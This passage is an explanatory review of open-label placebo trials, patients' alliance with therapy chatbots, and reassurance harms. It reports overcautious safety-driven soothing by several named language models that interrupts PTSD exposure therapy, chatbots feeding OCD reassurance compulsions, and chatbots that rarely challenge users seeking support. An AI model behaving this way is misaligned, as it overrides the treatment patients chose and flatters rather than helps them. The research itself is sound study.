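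The interval from 0.26 to 0.44 is the uncertainty about the average effect. The effect in a new setting, with different patients and a different complaint, could be further from that average, and Fendel and colleagues give a prediction interval for it of −0.17 to 0.87. They estimate that the true effect varies between settings with a standard deviation of about 0.25, and the prediction interval covers roughly two standard deviations either side of the average of 0.35. If true effects follow a bell curve, open placebos would do nothing or slightly worse than nothing in about 8% of settings.

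For people with a diagnosed condition, the prediction interval is much narrower, from 0.35 to 0.58. The results of those trials varied no more than chance would produce, but with 24 mostly small comparisons, real differences between conditions could have gone unnoticed.

Objective outcomes are measures that do not depend on the participant's opinion, such as blood pressure, wound healing or test performance. The average effect on these outcomes was close to zero and not significant. Spille and colleagues had found the same pattern in healthy people, with an effect of 0.43 on self-reports and −0.02 on objective outcomes.

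Fendel and colleagues called a rationale suggestive if it included at least one of the four standard points. Trials with a suggestive rationale found a clear benefit and trials with a plain one did not, but the difference between the two sets of trials was not significant (p = 0.14). The interval for plain rationales reaches 0.46, so they may work just as well. A rough calculation from the two intervals puts the advantage of a suggestive rationale between −0.1 and 0.6.

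Trials that varied only the explanation have had mixed results. In the pain experiment that Kube and colleagues cite, an open placebo worked better with a rationale than without one. Schaefer, Sahin and Berstecher (2018), in *Why do open-label placebos work?*, gave open placebos to people with hay fever, with or without a speech designed to raise their expectations. People who took the pills improved more than those who got no treatment, but the speech made no difference to allergic symptoms.

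### Why nobody can blind an open-label trial

In an ordinary drug trial, researchers blind the participants by hiding who is getting the drug. They cannot do this in an open-label placebo trial, because telling people they are taking a placebo is part of the treatment. Participants in the placebo group know that the researchers hope they will improve, and those in the other group know that they are not getting the placebo.

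Under a standard checklist for bias, every trial in the 2025 meta-analysis would have received the worst rating for this reason. Fendel and colleagues overrode that part of the checklist, arguing that the excitement of getting the placebo is inseparable from the placebo effect itself. That is reasonable if the excitement makes people feel better, but not if it only makes them report feeling better. Even with the relaxed rule, they rated only two of the 60 trials as having a low risk of bias.

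Some researchers control for disappointment in the comparison group by using a covert placebo. They might give everyone the same nasal spray, telling one group that it is a placebo that can reduce distress and the other that it serves a technical purpose. People in the second group don't know they are missing a treatment, so they have no reason to feel let down. In the seven comparisons of this kind, the effect was 0.50, which suggests that disappointment does not account for most of the benefit. Politeness could still account for most of it, because only the first group knows what result the researchers want.

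### A saline injection for back pain

Ashar, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Label Placebo Injection for Chronic Back Pain With Functional Neuroimaging*, looked for changes in patients' brains as well as in what they reported. They studied 101 adults who had had back pain for almost ten years on average. All continued their usual care, and 51 also received a single injection of salt water where their back hurt most. Before the injection, these patients watched two videos and talked with a sympathetic doctor. They learned that the injection was inert and that placebos can make the body release its own opioids even when people know they are getting one.

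A month later, pain on a 0-to-10 scale had fallen by 0.61 points more in the injection group than in the usual-care group. Among the patients who returned, pain had at least halved for 11 of 44 in the injection group and 7 of 47 in the usual-care group. After a year, the effect on pain was no longer significant, but the injection group still reported less depression, anger and anxiety, and better sleep.

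Patients lay in a brain scanner on a balloon that inflated and pressed painfully into their backs. After the placebo, activity related to this pain was lower in regions that process bodily sensation and higher in part of the prefrontal cortex. Connections between the prefrontal cortex and the brainstem also became stronger. Deceptive placebos produce similar changes in healthy volunteers, so the patients' reports probably reflect more than politeness.

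The trial cannot show that the salt water or the explanation helped. Usual-care patients did not watch videos, visit a private clinic or talk with a kind doctor, so the 0.61-point difference can be attributed only to the whole package. A therapy chatbot could provide some of that package without an injection.

It is also hard to predict who will benefit. Patients' initial expectations of the treatment did not predict their response, but those who felt most overwhelmed by their pain responded better. Caliskan and colleagues describe a study of irritable bowel syndrome in which such patients responded less.

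### Whether the standard rationale is honest

An open-label placebo avoids deceiving the patient about what is in the pill, but the doctor could still mislead her about what it is likely to do. Kaptchuk's team told patients that clinical studies had shown placebo pills to produce "significant improvement in IBS symptoms through mind-body self-healing processes". None of those studies was a randomized comparison of open placebos with no treatment, because this trial was the first. The team therefore offered evidence about concealed placebos as a reason to expect relief from open ones. That expectation was untested when patients heard it, though the trial's results later supported it.

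The four points have problems too. "Powerful" overstates an average effect of 0.35, which Fendel and colleagues call small. The comparison with Pavlov's dogs suggests a reliable bodily reaction, but the pooled effect on objective outcomes is not significant. "Self-healing" may lead a patient to think her illness is going away when only her experience of it has changed, as happened with the placebo inhalers in asthma. Like Susan's remark about the eye drops, the rationale could leave a patient with a false belief without containing a plain lie.

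Defenders have good answers to part of this criticism. Kaptchuk and colleagues point out that irritable bowel syndrome, depression and chronic pain are largely a matter of what patients feel. For those conditions, a change in self-reports is the benefit patients want, and a null result on blood pressure is irrelevant. They also say their script accurately describes what researchers know about placebo effects and fosters a "positive but realistic expectancy".

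The null result is also uncertain. Its interval reaches 0.29, and Fendel and colleagues note that deceptive placebos have an effect of only 0.13 on observer-rated outcomes. An effect of that size would be easy to miss in 17 comparisons. Researchers long thought that deceptive placebos worked by suggestion alone, until they found that the body's own opioids were involved. The brain scans of the back-pain patients may be an early sign that open placebos also have a physiological mechanism.

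These answers justify telling a patient that a placebo may relieve her symptoms, but not calling the effect powerful or implying that it heals disease. A more accurate script might say that many people with her condition feel somewhat better after taking pills they know to be inert, that the average benefit is modest, and that nobody has shown that the pills change the underlying illness. This would still give her a reason to hope, and it might even work better, since people tend to discount promises that sound too good. But it might also work less well, in which case some of the benefit measured so far depends on exaggeration. The trials with plain rationales cannot settle this, because they gave patients no reason to hope rather than a modest one.

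Open placebos also don't suit every patient. Frey Nascimento, Bakis and colleagues (2025), in *Talking placebo*, held online discussions with six patients who had back pain, migraine or nausea from chemotherapy. Some would take an open placebo from a doctor they trusted, while others rejected the idea. A few comments described it as self-deception, and some patients said they would rather be deceived. Six volunteers cannot show how common such views are. The AMA would still allow a patient with these views to agree in advance to receive a placebo at some point without knowing when.

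### Explaining the placebo from a distance

Most trials have relied on a clinician being in the same room as the patient, which is impossible with a chatbot. Kube and colleagues had planned an in-person trial for hay fever, but the Covid-19 pandemic forced them to run it remotely. A psychology student explained the placebo to 54 people over video. She was warm and asked about their lives with half of them, and was neutral and kept to the procedure with the other half. Then 28 people took placebo pills, sent by post, for two weeks alongside their usual treatment, while the other 26 continued with their usual treatment alone. The table shows how far the average allergy score fell, on a scale with a maximum of 18.

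| Conversation | With placebo | Without placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Warm | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Neutral | 1.3 | 3.8 |

Overall, symptoms fell slightly less with the placebo than without it, but the difference could easily be due to chance. After the researchers adjusted for starting scores, warmth seemed to help people who took the placebo, whereas those without it did better after the neutral conversation. It is plausible that warmth would help people taking a placebo, but odd that the others did better without it. With 13 or 14 people in each group, the whole pattern may be due to chance.

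Kube and colleagues think the lack of physical contact is the most likely reason for the failure. They also suggest that enthusiasm may have faded during the two or three days the pills spent in the post, and that the pandemic may have been a distraction. A simpler explanation is that the trial was too small. They had planned it to detect a large effect of about 0.8. If the true effect were 0.47, the average for patients in the 2025 meta-analysis, a trial of 54 people would fail to detect it about 60% of the time.

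*Imaginary pills and open-label placebos can reduce test anxiety* (Buergler, Sezer and colleagues, 2023) describes a larger remote trial that succeeded. In this trial, 173 students who were nervous about an exam met a member of the research team on Zoom. One group received real placebo pills and a version of the standard rationale. Students in another group each designed an imaginary pill. They described how they wanted to feel, chose the pill's size, colour and packaging, and practised taking it in their imagination. Both groups took their pills twice a day for three weeks. The control group talked about the exam and their worries but got neither treatment.

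Test anxiety, on a scale from 20 to 80, fell by 4.2 points with the imaginary pill and 4.8 with the real placebo, and rose by 1.4 in the control group. The two treatments together had an effect size of 0.71 compared with the control group, and did not differ significantly. Their effect on exam grades was less certain. Among the 120 students with a numerical grade, those with either kind of pill averaged about 4.9 out of 6 and the control group 4.6, a borderline significant difference.

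The control group had shorter conversations (20 minutes on average, compared with 29 for the real placebo and 44 for the imaginary pill), and just over half of its members were disappointed to be in it. Whether an imaginary pill is a placebo is also debatable, because picturing oneself calm twice a day resembles relaxation or hypnosis and may be useful in itself.

*Reducing Emotional Distress with Open-Label Placebos* (Schienle and Kogler, 2024) gives another reason for caution. The researchers showed upsetting pictures to 183 people who had taken a real placebo, taken an imaginary one or learned to reinterpret what they saw. The groups felt about equally bad and had similar blood pressure and pulse. There was no group without a technique, so the study can't show whether all the techniques helped or none did.

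Buergler and colleagues suggest that their students may have been more used to online conversations than the hay-fever patients were. The complaint may matter too, since worry about an exam probably responds to expectation more readily than a reaction to pollen does. Either way, physical contact does not seem essential. But a person gave the explanation live in both trials, so neither shows whether a machine could do it.

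### The missing chatbot trial

A search of PubMed, a large index of medical research, for studies published since 2024 turned up no trial in which a chatbot gave the rationale for an open-label placebo. Parts of the procedure have worked without a live clinician. The back-pain patients got some of their explanation from videos, and in the hot-water experiment described earlier, on-screen text with a recorded voice produced a placebo effect, though that placebo was given deceptively. In a conversation, unlike with a video or recording, the patient can object. If she asks whether sugar pills really do anything, a language model may promise a benefit that no study supports.

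Running such a trial remotely would be practical. *Safety and User Experience* reports a two-week trial in which 160 adults across the United States used one of two versions of Woebot, a mental health chatbot. One version used generative AI and the other followed fixed rules, so the researchers could isolate what the generative AI added.

Exam anxiety would be a good place to start, because Buergler's team has a procedure that works online and grades do not rely on self-report. Four groups would receive the same placebo pills. Two would learn about the pills from a person in a text chat and two from a chatbot, and everyone would be told truthfully which it was. Within each pair, one group would get the standard rationale and the other the more modest wording. A fifth group would discuss the exam with the chatbot for just as long but receive no placebo.

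Right after the conversation, the researchers would ask what each student thought was in the pills and how much improvement they expected. They would also have to read the chatbot's replies to check that it had kept to the evidence. Without this check, they couldn't rule out that a good result came from claims nobody had approved.

The trial would need to be much larger than the existing ones. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d at the usual 5% level of significance, a comparison of two groups needs roughly this many people:

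people per group = 16 ÷ d²

Detecting the average open-placebo effect of 0.35 would take about 130 people in each group. Detecting a difference of 0.2 between the chatbot and the human would take 400 people assigned to each. Half of each 400 would hear the modest wording, so the same 800 people could also show whether it reduces the benefit to patients.

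## The bond between patients and chatbots

In most open-label placebo trials, a friendly person took time to explain the pills, and some of the benefit may have come from that person. In *Components of placebo effect* (2008), Kaptchuk's team had already tested how much a friendly practitioner adds to a placebo. They divided 262 adults with irritable bowel syndrome into three groups for three weeks. One group stayed on a waiting list. Another had sham acupuncture, with a device that only appears to pierce the skin, from practitioners who kept conversation to a minimum. The third had the same sham acupuncture from practitioners who were warm, attentive and confident.

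According to *When Your Doctor “Gets It” and “Gets You”*, these practitioners followed instructions to tell patients they had a lot of experience with the treatment and to pause for 20 seconds of thoughtful silence during the procedure. The table shows the average results after three weeks.

| Outcome | Waiting list | Sham acupuncture, reserved practitioner | Sham acupuncture, warm practitioner |
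|---|---|---|---|
| Overall change (1 to 7, where 4 is no change) | 3.8 | 4.3 | 5.0 |
| Patients reporting adequate relief | 28% | 44% | 62% |
| Fall in symptom severity | 30 | 42 | 82 |
| Gain in quality of life | 3.6 | 4.1 | 9.3 |

Warmth raised the number of patients with adequate relief by about as much as the sham needles did. It accounted for 40 of the 52 points between the third group and the waiting list on symptom severity. Patients with a warm practitioner did about 0.5 standard deviations better on overall change than those with a reserved one.

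Because the researchers assigned patients at random, the trial is good evidence that a carer's manner affects how patients say they feel. But it doesn't isolate the effect of the bond, because a practitioner who mentions long experience also raises expectancy, and a longer conversation gives the patient more attention. Patients reported all four outcomes themselves, so some of the difference may be politeness.

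### How researchers measure the alliance

The 2008 trial varied what practitioners did. Researchers usually find out how patients feel about a carer by asking them, most often with the Working Alliance Inventory. In its short version, patients rate 12 statements from 1 to 5, with four statements for each of Bordin's components. One bond statement is "My therapist and I respect each other", one goal statement is "We agree on what is important for me to work on", and one task statement is "I believe the way we are working with my problem is correct". The woman on the social anxiety course might give the bond statement a 5 and the task statement a 2 if she likes the person who writes to her but finds the exercises pointless.

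The largest synthesis of this research, *The Alliance in Adult Psychotherapy* (Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues, 2018), pooled 295 samples with about 30,000 patients and found a correlation of 0.28 between alliance and outcome (95% interval 0.26 to 0.30). Alliance therefore accounts for about 8% of the variation in outcomes, compared with 3% for patients' expectations. If both scores follow a bell curve, about 59% of patients with an above-average alliance will have an above-average outcome.

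The link between alliance and outcome was similar for cognitive behavioural, psychodynamic and other therapies, and weaker for substance use and eating disorders. The adjusted correlation with outcome was 0.22 for alliance in the first five sessions and 0.30 for alliance near the end of treatment. The early figure is more useful for prediction, and *The reciprocal relationship between alliance and early treatment symptoms* (2022) estimates that early alliance accounts for about 5% of the variation in outcome.

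These studies used 39 different questionnaires, and even the best-established ones share less than half of their variance. Two studies of "alliance" may therefore measure somewhat different things.

For therapy by internet, email, video or phone, Flückiger's team found almost the same correlation, 0.275, in 23 samples. *Conceptual Invariance, Trajectories, and Outcome Associations of Working Alliance* (Luo, Bugatti and colleagues, 2022) cites another meta-analysis, of 20 studies of internet programmes, that found a correlation of 0.20 (0.14 to 0.26). Many of these treatments involved a human therapist, so we can learn little from either figure about software working alone.

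### Scores for chatbots

People showed signs of attachment to therapy chatbots before today's language models existed. According to *Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults*, users in a two-week trial of Woebot in 2017 called the program "he", "a friend" and a "fun little dude", although its developers had deliberately given it a robotic name.

In *Evidence of Human-Level Bonds Established With a Digital Conversational Agent*, Darcy, Daniels and colleagues (2021) gave Woebot's users the Working Alliance Inventory, replacing "therapist" with "Woebot". In *Evaluating the Therapeutic Alliance With a Free-Text CBT Conversational Agent (Wysa)*, Beatty, Malik and colleagues (2022) did the same for users of Wysa, another chatbot based on CBT, who had symptoms of anxiety or depression.

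More recent figures come from Ash, whose developers trained its language model on records of therapy. Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health*, studied 299 American adults with at least moderate depression or anxiety. They have since extended their data to September 2026.

| Chatbot | Sample | Time of rating | Whole scale | Bond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
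| Woebot | 36,070 users, 2019–2020 | Within 5 days | 3.36 | 3.84 |
| Wysa | 1,205 users, published 2022 | Within 5 days | 3.64 | 3.98 |
| Ash | 299 users enrolled, 2025–2026 | Week 6 | 3.96 | 4.09 |

For comparison, Darcy and colleagues cite average bond scores of 4.0 in individual CBT with a human therapist and 3.8 in group CBT. Therabot's ratings were also close to those of human therapists. In the Stockholm trial, Hlynsson and colleagues detected no difference in patients' weekly alliance ratings between AI and human feedback (p = .17).

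The chatbots' ratings in the table are probably too high. Darcy's team invited 177,212 people to take part, and only a fifth completed the questionnaires in time. Someone who disliked Woebot could delete it, whereas a patient who dislikes her therapist may hesitate to cancel the next appointment. Woebot's users also answered inside the chat, so they were telling Woebot itself whether they thought it liked them. Hull and colleagues included only people who completed at least one follow-up. Employees of the companies that made the chatbots helped write all three papers.

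The comparison with human therapy is also uneven, because the scores for human therapy were collected two to eight weeks into treatment. A high rating after five days may reflect a good first impression. Wysa's average rose three days later, but only 226 of the 1,205 users rated it a second time.

### What the scores mean without a second person

The Working Alliance Inventory is designed for two people who can like, respect and agree with each other. When researchers replace "therapist" with a chatbot's name in the inventory's statements, users have to decide what those statements mean. A high score might reflect a relationship, satisfaction with a product, or anthropomorphism, the tendency to attribute human feelings to things that may not have them.

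Satisfaction alone does not explain Woebot's scores well. Users gave their highest rating, 4.20, to "Woebot and I respect each other" and their lowest, 2.53, to a statement that the sessions had made it clearer how they might change. Users who were merely satisfied with a self-help product would presumably give their highest ratings to statements that it had helped.

But there is some evidence that the answers reflect a general impression. Cronbach's alpha, which normally runs from 0 to 1, measures how consistently people answer the items of a scale. It is typically between 0.81 and 0.87 for the main alliance scales in human therapy. It was 0.96 for Ash and 0.95 for the six-item scale in the Stockholm trial, so people who agreed with one statement tended to agree with the rest. They may have been rating how much they liked the service, although a close working relationship could produce the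 same pattern.

Anthropomorphism could explain why Woebot's users agreed with the statement "I believe Woebot likes me" (average rating 3.89), even though Woebot reminded them that it was not a person and talked about its robot friends. In Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine's *Generative Confidants* (2026), 24 people who often used general chatbots for emotional support kept diaries for two weeks. The chatbots' personal and positive language seemed to build trust and to discourage users from remembering that they were talking to a machine.

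Users may not take the statements literally, though. Someone who agrees that she and Woebot respect each other may only mean that it has never been rude to her. If the scores depended mainly on imagining a person, telling patients that a human was writing should raise the scores. In the Stockholm trial, patients told that an AI wrote their feedback rated the alliance 0.65 points lower than those told it was a human, but the interval ran from 2.86 points lower to 1.57 points higher. The result is only weak evidence against anthropomorphism, because many patients doubted what they were told.

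Luo and colleagues tried to address the wording problem in a study of 145 adults with mild symptoms, who used an online self-help programme either alone or with text or video messages from a clinician. Items such as "the program seems bored or impatient with me" made little sense, so they kept only four that users and experts had judged suitable in earlier research, including "I feel friendly toward the program" and "The program is supportive".

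The four items seemed to measure the same thing with and without a clinician, so it is reasonable to compare the groups' scores, but only on those items. None of them covers whether the programme likes or respects the user, so the study doesn't show whether the original bond items work for software. One of the four measures confidence in the programme and its techniques, which is close to expectancy. Some of what researchers call alliance with a programme may therefore be hope that it will work.

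When a human supports an online course, the patient's alliance may also be split between the person and the course. Schaeuffele and colleagues suggest that patients' bond may be with the person guiding them, while their agreement on goals and tasks is with the programme. The woman on the social anxiety course, for example, could feel close to whoever writes her feedback but get her sense of direction from the chapters.

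Evidence from interviews does not depend on the wording of a scale. In *The Digital Therapeutic Alliance With Mental Health Chatbots*, a 2025 diary study of Woebot and Wysa, 18 of 26 participants described a strong or light bond with at least one of the two chatbots. Behaviour is harder to interpret. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, a 2026 survey, found that people who reported a stronger alliance used their chatbot more often, though not for longer at a time. Attachment could explain this, but so could satisfaction with the service.

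These explanations are compatible. The scores show that many people feel well treated by a chatbot, but the same score may not mean the same thing for a chatbot as for a therapist. The bond items are the least comparable because they depend most on there being someone on the other side.

### Whether the bond comes before improvement

Even in human therapy, the correlation between alliance and outcome could arise because patients who are getting better think more highly of their therapist. The correlation is stronger late in treatment, which fits this explanation, although Flückiger and colleagues point out that measurements taken close together in time tend to correlate more strongly.

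They tested the idea with 66 studies that reported the correlation both before and after adjusting for other factors, such as how ill patients were at the start and how much they improved early on. Adjustment reduced the average correlation only from 0.25 to 0.22. These factors therefore do not explain most of the link, at least as far as the studies measured them.

Researchers can also follow patients from week to week. Hlynsson and colleagues did this for the patients in the Stockholm trial who received feedback. They averaged alliance and anxiety scores over three phases (weeks 1–3, 4–6 and 7–8) and fitted a cross-lagged model, which uses both scores in one phase to predict each score in the next. Leaving out the constants, the results were:

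next anxiety = 0.98 × current anxiety − 0.11 × current alliance

next alliance = 0.85 × current alliance + 0.03 × current anxiety

If two patients are equally anxious in the first phase but one rates the alliance five points higher, the model predicts that her anxiety will be about 0.6 points lower than the other's in the second phase and about one point lower in the third. These are small differences on the trial's 68-point questionnaire.

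The coefficient of −0.11 was statistically significant (p = .037), with an interval from −0.22 to −0.01. The coefficient for the opposite direction, from anxiety to later alliance, was not significant (p = .26). If improvement strengthened the bond, less anxious patients should later have rated the alliance higher, but the estimate pointed to slightly lower ratings. The trial therefore offers some support for the view that the bond comes before improvement.

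The support is weak, as Hlynsson and colleagues acknowledge. They added this analysis after registering the trial, it covers only the 86 people with complete data, and the result would no longer be statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests they ran. They also compared different people rather than the same person at different times. A patient who trusts others easily might both rate the alliance highly and improve faster, without either causing the other. They tried a model that separates such lasting differences between people from changes within each person, but had too little data for it to work.

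The analysis also combined patients who had AI feedback with those who had human feedback, so it can't show that the link holds for AI. If a bond with the writer of the feedback reduces anxiety, patients who received feedback should have done better than those who took the course alone. The trial found no such benefit, though it could have missed one.

Other studies of online treatment also link a stronger alliance to better outcomes. *Working alliance and adherence mediate the effect of guidance* attributes part of the benefit of human guidance in a web programme for depression to a stronger alliance and to patients sticking with the programme. Hlynsson and colleagues cite a study of online CBT for social anxiety in which a stronger alliance one week was associated with less anxiety the next. They also cite a study of a cancer-support app with a scripted chatbot, in which users who agreed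 more with its goals and tasks were less distressed later.

In Luo's study, by contrast, alliance predicted later symptoms only among people who received video messages from a clinician. That group had about 44 people, so the result could be due to chance. It could also mean that liking a programme does little good unless someone is there to build on it.

The data on Ash are consistent with the bond improving symptoms or with improvement strengthening the bond. Users who rated the alliance higher in week two had less depression and anxiety in week six, and alliance accounted for about a tenth of the variation in each. But some users may already have felt better by week two and credited Ash. A good bond also didn't guarantee improvement. Hull and colleagues classed 57% of users as non-responders, even though the average alliance score in week six was nearly 4 out of 5.

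Flückiger and colleagues consider it ethically and conceptually impossible to assign patients at random to a strong or a weak alliance. Researchers can still randomize what a carer does, as Kaptchuk's team did. A chatbot makes this easier because it can give two groups the same exercises and forecasts of improvement but use warmer language with one. If the warmer language strengthened the bond without changing expectancy, and anxiety then fell more in that group, the bond would be a likely cause.

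### Whether a one-sided bond is an alliance

If a trial found that a warmer chatbot helped people more, some would take this as proof that patients can have an alliance with it. Others would say that an alliance needs two parties who care about the work, and that the chatbot has only produced the feelings that normally go with one.

The first view is that an alliance should be judged by what it does for the patient. It helps her if it gives her confidence, a shared plan and a reason to continue when the exercises are unpleasant. She never observes her therapist's concern directly, only what the therapist says and does, so a bored therapist who hides it well might help her as much as a devoted one. The warm practitioners in the 2008 study were acting on instructions, and their patients still felt better. Darcy and colleagues take a similar position when they treat users' ratings as evidence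 that software can form a therapeutic bond.

The standard definitions support the second view. According to *Responsible Relations*, a review of text-based therapy, Bordin's idea of the bond includes "mutual trust". *Therapeutic Alliance in Online and Face-to-face Psychological Treatment* describes the psychologist Muran's view that patient and therapist negotiate over each other's needs and desires. If a chatbot has no needs and trusts nobody, it can't take part in either. On this view, a patient who strongly agrees that she and the chatbot respect each other is mistaken, and averaging thousands of such answers doesn't correct the error.

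Flückiger and colleagues give an example of negotiation. In his fifth session, a man with generalized anxiety wants his therapist, as the expert, to tell him what to do, but dismisses the diary they had agreed on as "damned silly stuff". The therapist asks what exactly seemed silly, without insisting on the diary or dropping it, and learns that the man is afraid of what an honest look at his wilder past might do to his settled family life. They begin to work out how to proceed in steps.

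A chatbot that immediately offered him something easier might have scored higher for agreement on tasks, but the fear would have stayed hidden. This is a reason to doubt high scores for agreeable software. Volpato and colleagues cite 2025 Anthropic research, which found that the company's chatbot Claude rarely challenged people who sought emotional support, except for safety reasons.

Someone who judges an alliance by its function can accept this criticism, because negotiation is a behaviour. Developers could train a chatbot to question a patient's goals, and researchers could test whether that helps. The remaining disagreement is whether it matters that the chatbot doesn't care about the patient, if it behaves exactly as a caring therapist would.

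Whether a chatbot cares about a patient may matter in situations nobody planned for. A therapist who cares may notice that a patient has gone quiet and phone her, or may admit that the therapy isn't working and find her someone better. A chatbot will do such things only if its training or design leads it to, so patients who take its warmth as a sign of concern may rely on it for help it won't give. Human therapists fail in this way too, and a well-designed chatbot might be more dependable than a tired therapist, so this is a reason to test what chatbots do in such cases.

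It also matters whether the benefit depends on a false belief. The bond resembles an open-label placebo if the program's encouragement helps the woman on the course even when she knows that the program may feel nothing, and a deceptive placebo if it helps only while she believes that someone cares. The evidence is mixed. Users gave Woebot high bond scores even though it told them it was not a person, but in the label experiments, people felt less supported by the same words when they thought an AI had written them.

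The functional view is more useful for predicting who will improve, because researchers can measure what a patient feels and does without deciding what the chatbot is. It works best for goals and tasks, where a patient can judge for herself whether the plan suits her. Statements about liking and respect need different wording, such as "I feel at ease telling Woebot what went wrong this week." A patient could answer that truthfully whether or not Woebot can like anyone, and it would capture much of what a bond does for her.

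## When reassurance and raised hopes do harm

A patient who trusts a chatbot may believe its alarming mistakes as readily as its encouragement. She may also keep going back to it for comfort, or stay at home with a serious illness because it told her not to worry. Making the chatbot warmer or more confident would not prevent any of these harms and could make some of them worse.

### Alarming text and nocebo effects

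As the finasteride study described earlier suggests, a warning can help produce the symptoms it describes. AI text could have the same effect without anyone intending it. Blease points out that patients often read more into their online medical notes than clinicians expect, so an AI-written summary that hints at a poor outlook could make them anxious. The AI may also be wrong. Suppose a chatbot incorrectly tells the woman on the social anxiety course that speaking up in meetings often brings on panic attacks. At the next meeting she monitors her heartbeat, notices it speeding up and takes this for the start of an attack, which makes her heart beat even faster. The experience seems to confirm the error, and a correction the next day may not undo its effect. This is plausible, but nobody knows yet how often it happens.

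One remedy is to state the same fact in positive terms. A doctor who would normally say that 20% of people get side effects from a drug can say instead that 80% do not. Blease suggests that language models could do this more consistently than clinicians.

Each of these sentences draws attention to a different group of patients, so choosing between them is not neutral. A carer who mentions the risk has to word it somehow, so she can't avoid influencing the patient. But that doesn't make every true wording acceptable. A patient who is still deciding whether to take the drug might accept it after hearing "80%" and refuse it after hearing "20%", in which case the wording has determined her decision. Once she has decided to take it, the hopeful wording mainly affects how she feels while taking the drug.

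A carer could therefore give both numbers before the patient decides ("of 100 people, about 20 get side effects and 80 don't") and emphasize the reassuring one afterwards. This may reduce the protection against nocebo effects, but the patient makes the decision knowing both numbers.

Giving patients more information sometimes reassures them more than changing how a risk is worded. If 20 of 100 people on a drug had headaches in a trial, and so did 15 of 100 on a placebo, the drug accounts for only about five of the 20. A patient who knows this has less reason to blame the drug for an ordinary headache. Reassurance is not enough when a side effect is rare but dangerous. A patient who is told that 99.9% of people avoid liver damage also needs to know that yellowing skin means she should stop the drug and call a doctor.

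### Reassurance in obsessive-compulsive disorder and health anxiety

People with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) have distressing, unwanted thoughts (obsessions) and do things to relieve the distress (compulsions). Asking for reassurance can be a compulsion. *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* (Zaboski, Sugino and King, 2026) gives the example of a patient who fears catching HIV from a door handle.

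If he asks a chatbot about it and learns that this cannot happen, his fear falls within seconds. The relief rewards him for asking, so he is more likely to ask next time. He also doesn't learn that he could have tolerated the doubt until it faded. An hour later he wonders whether he had a cut on his hand, which the first answer didn't mention, and he asks again. Every detailed answer gives him more to doubt. Health anxiety can follow the same course, with a headache or a skipped heartbeat in place of the door handle.

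The standard psychological treatment for OCD, exposure and response prevention, breaks this loop. Patients deliberately face what they fear and resist the compulsion. They learn from the difference between what they predicted and what happened, and they have to stay uncertain for a while to notice that difference.

Zaboski and colleagues use the term "therapeutic friction" for the discomfort, delay and uncertainty this requires. The amount a patient experiences depends on how fast an answer comes, how certain it sounds, how closely it fits his particular fear, how hard it is to ask, and how often he can ask before someone refuses. A chatbot removes friction in all of these ways. His wife will get tired of the question, and a therapist can teach her not to answer it, but a chatbot will usually answer even the twentieth time. It may also accept the premise of his fear and list unlikely ways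 he could have caught the virus.

Barkhuff (2026) looked for this pattern in *Reassurance Robots*, a study of 100 posts about AI on a Reddit forum for people with OCD. In 31 of them, people described compulsions that involved AI. They asked it for reassurance, confessed to it or had it make decisions for them. Some used ChatGPT to avoid bothering their parents or friends. One suspected that friends now thought the OCD had improved, when the questions were going to ChatGPT instead. This is worrying because friends and relatives are often the ones who notice that someone needs help.

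The chatbots behaved inconsistently. One person reported that ChatGPT had stopped answering reassurance questions, and another that an AI had encouraged compulsions. A third wrote that AI reassurance always helped, but the reassurance loop would also produce quick relief, so that report tells us little about longer-term effects.

Barkhuff coded the posts alone and did not choose them at random, and people may be more likely to post when they are struggling. The posts show that the loop occurs with chatbots, but not how common it is or whether chatbots worsen OCD more than other sources of reassurance do. The loop is also older than chatbots. *Interactions of Technology and Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Symptomatology in Adults*, an interview study, describes a participant who saw a video about a patient who developed liver disease after eating a lot of a food the participant also liked. The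 participant had spent hours every day since then researching diet and health.

Some reassurance does teach people something. *Can I Trust My Body?* (2026) is a first-person account of three years of using ChatGPT during panic attacks. An answer could calm the writer but leave them wanting to check again. Over time, however, the writer went from searching for serious illnesses to recognizing familiar symptoms and getting on with the day. The account proposes judging a chatbot by whether the person stops checking and whether the same worry comes back less often.

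Zaboski and colleagues argue that reassurance from an AI may weaken what patients learn from exposure therapy because it resembles reassurance from relatives, which is often associated with worse symptoms and a poorer response to treatment. They say no study has yet tested this.

A careful clinician or caregiver answers a new question once. If the patient rephrases it, she explains why another answer would not help and supports the patient while the doubt passes. Zaboski and colleagues suggest that patients practise limiting the reassurance they seek from chatbots in steps. They might begin by asking one question without rephrasing it, then make small decisions before consulting the chatbot, and later decide without it. Patients can also instruct a chatbot to refuse reassurance, but a distressed person can open a new session, and testing whether the block still works can become a compulsion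 too. No trial evidence supports any of these strategies.

A chatbot also can't rely on users to mention their OCD, because many don't know they have it. Barkhuff cites a report that up to 75% of US cases are undiagnosed. A more practical signal is what makes the person stop asking. Someone seeking reassurance stops when the answer feels right, rather than when a task such as planning an exposure exercise is finished.

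### Comfort that interrupts exposure exercises

Comfort can also disrupt treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder. In prolonged exposure, a therapist asks the patient to describe a traumatic memory aloud and in detail, and to keep her attention on it even when she is very distressed. The patient learns that she can bear to remember, but she may draw the opposite conclusion if the therapist steps in to soothe her.

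In *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful*, Suhas, Sherrill and colleagues (2026) tested four language models on 250 moments from simulated sessions of this kind. In one, a patient relives a car crash, frozen in the seat and facing oncoming traffic. A therapist following the protocol would only ask for a distress rating. Qwen 3.5 told the patient that they were safe in the room and started a breathing exercise. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite did much the same and mentioned emergency services and crisis lines. In other cases, Gemini responded as if the memory were a current event, and told a patient recalling a hostage situation to follow the instructions of the authorities on the scene.

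Three other AI models judged the replies. The table shows how often each tested model used the phrase "you are safe" across all the scenarios. The scores are on a scale from 0 to 1 and cover only the largest group, the 175 scenarios in which the patient seemed to be getting worse.

| Model | Replies with "you are safe" | Suitable for the therapy | Followed the protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 34% | 0.90 | 0.57 |
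| Qwen 3.5 122B | 37% | 0.61 | 0.36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 42% | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 2% | 0.48 | 0.23 |

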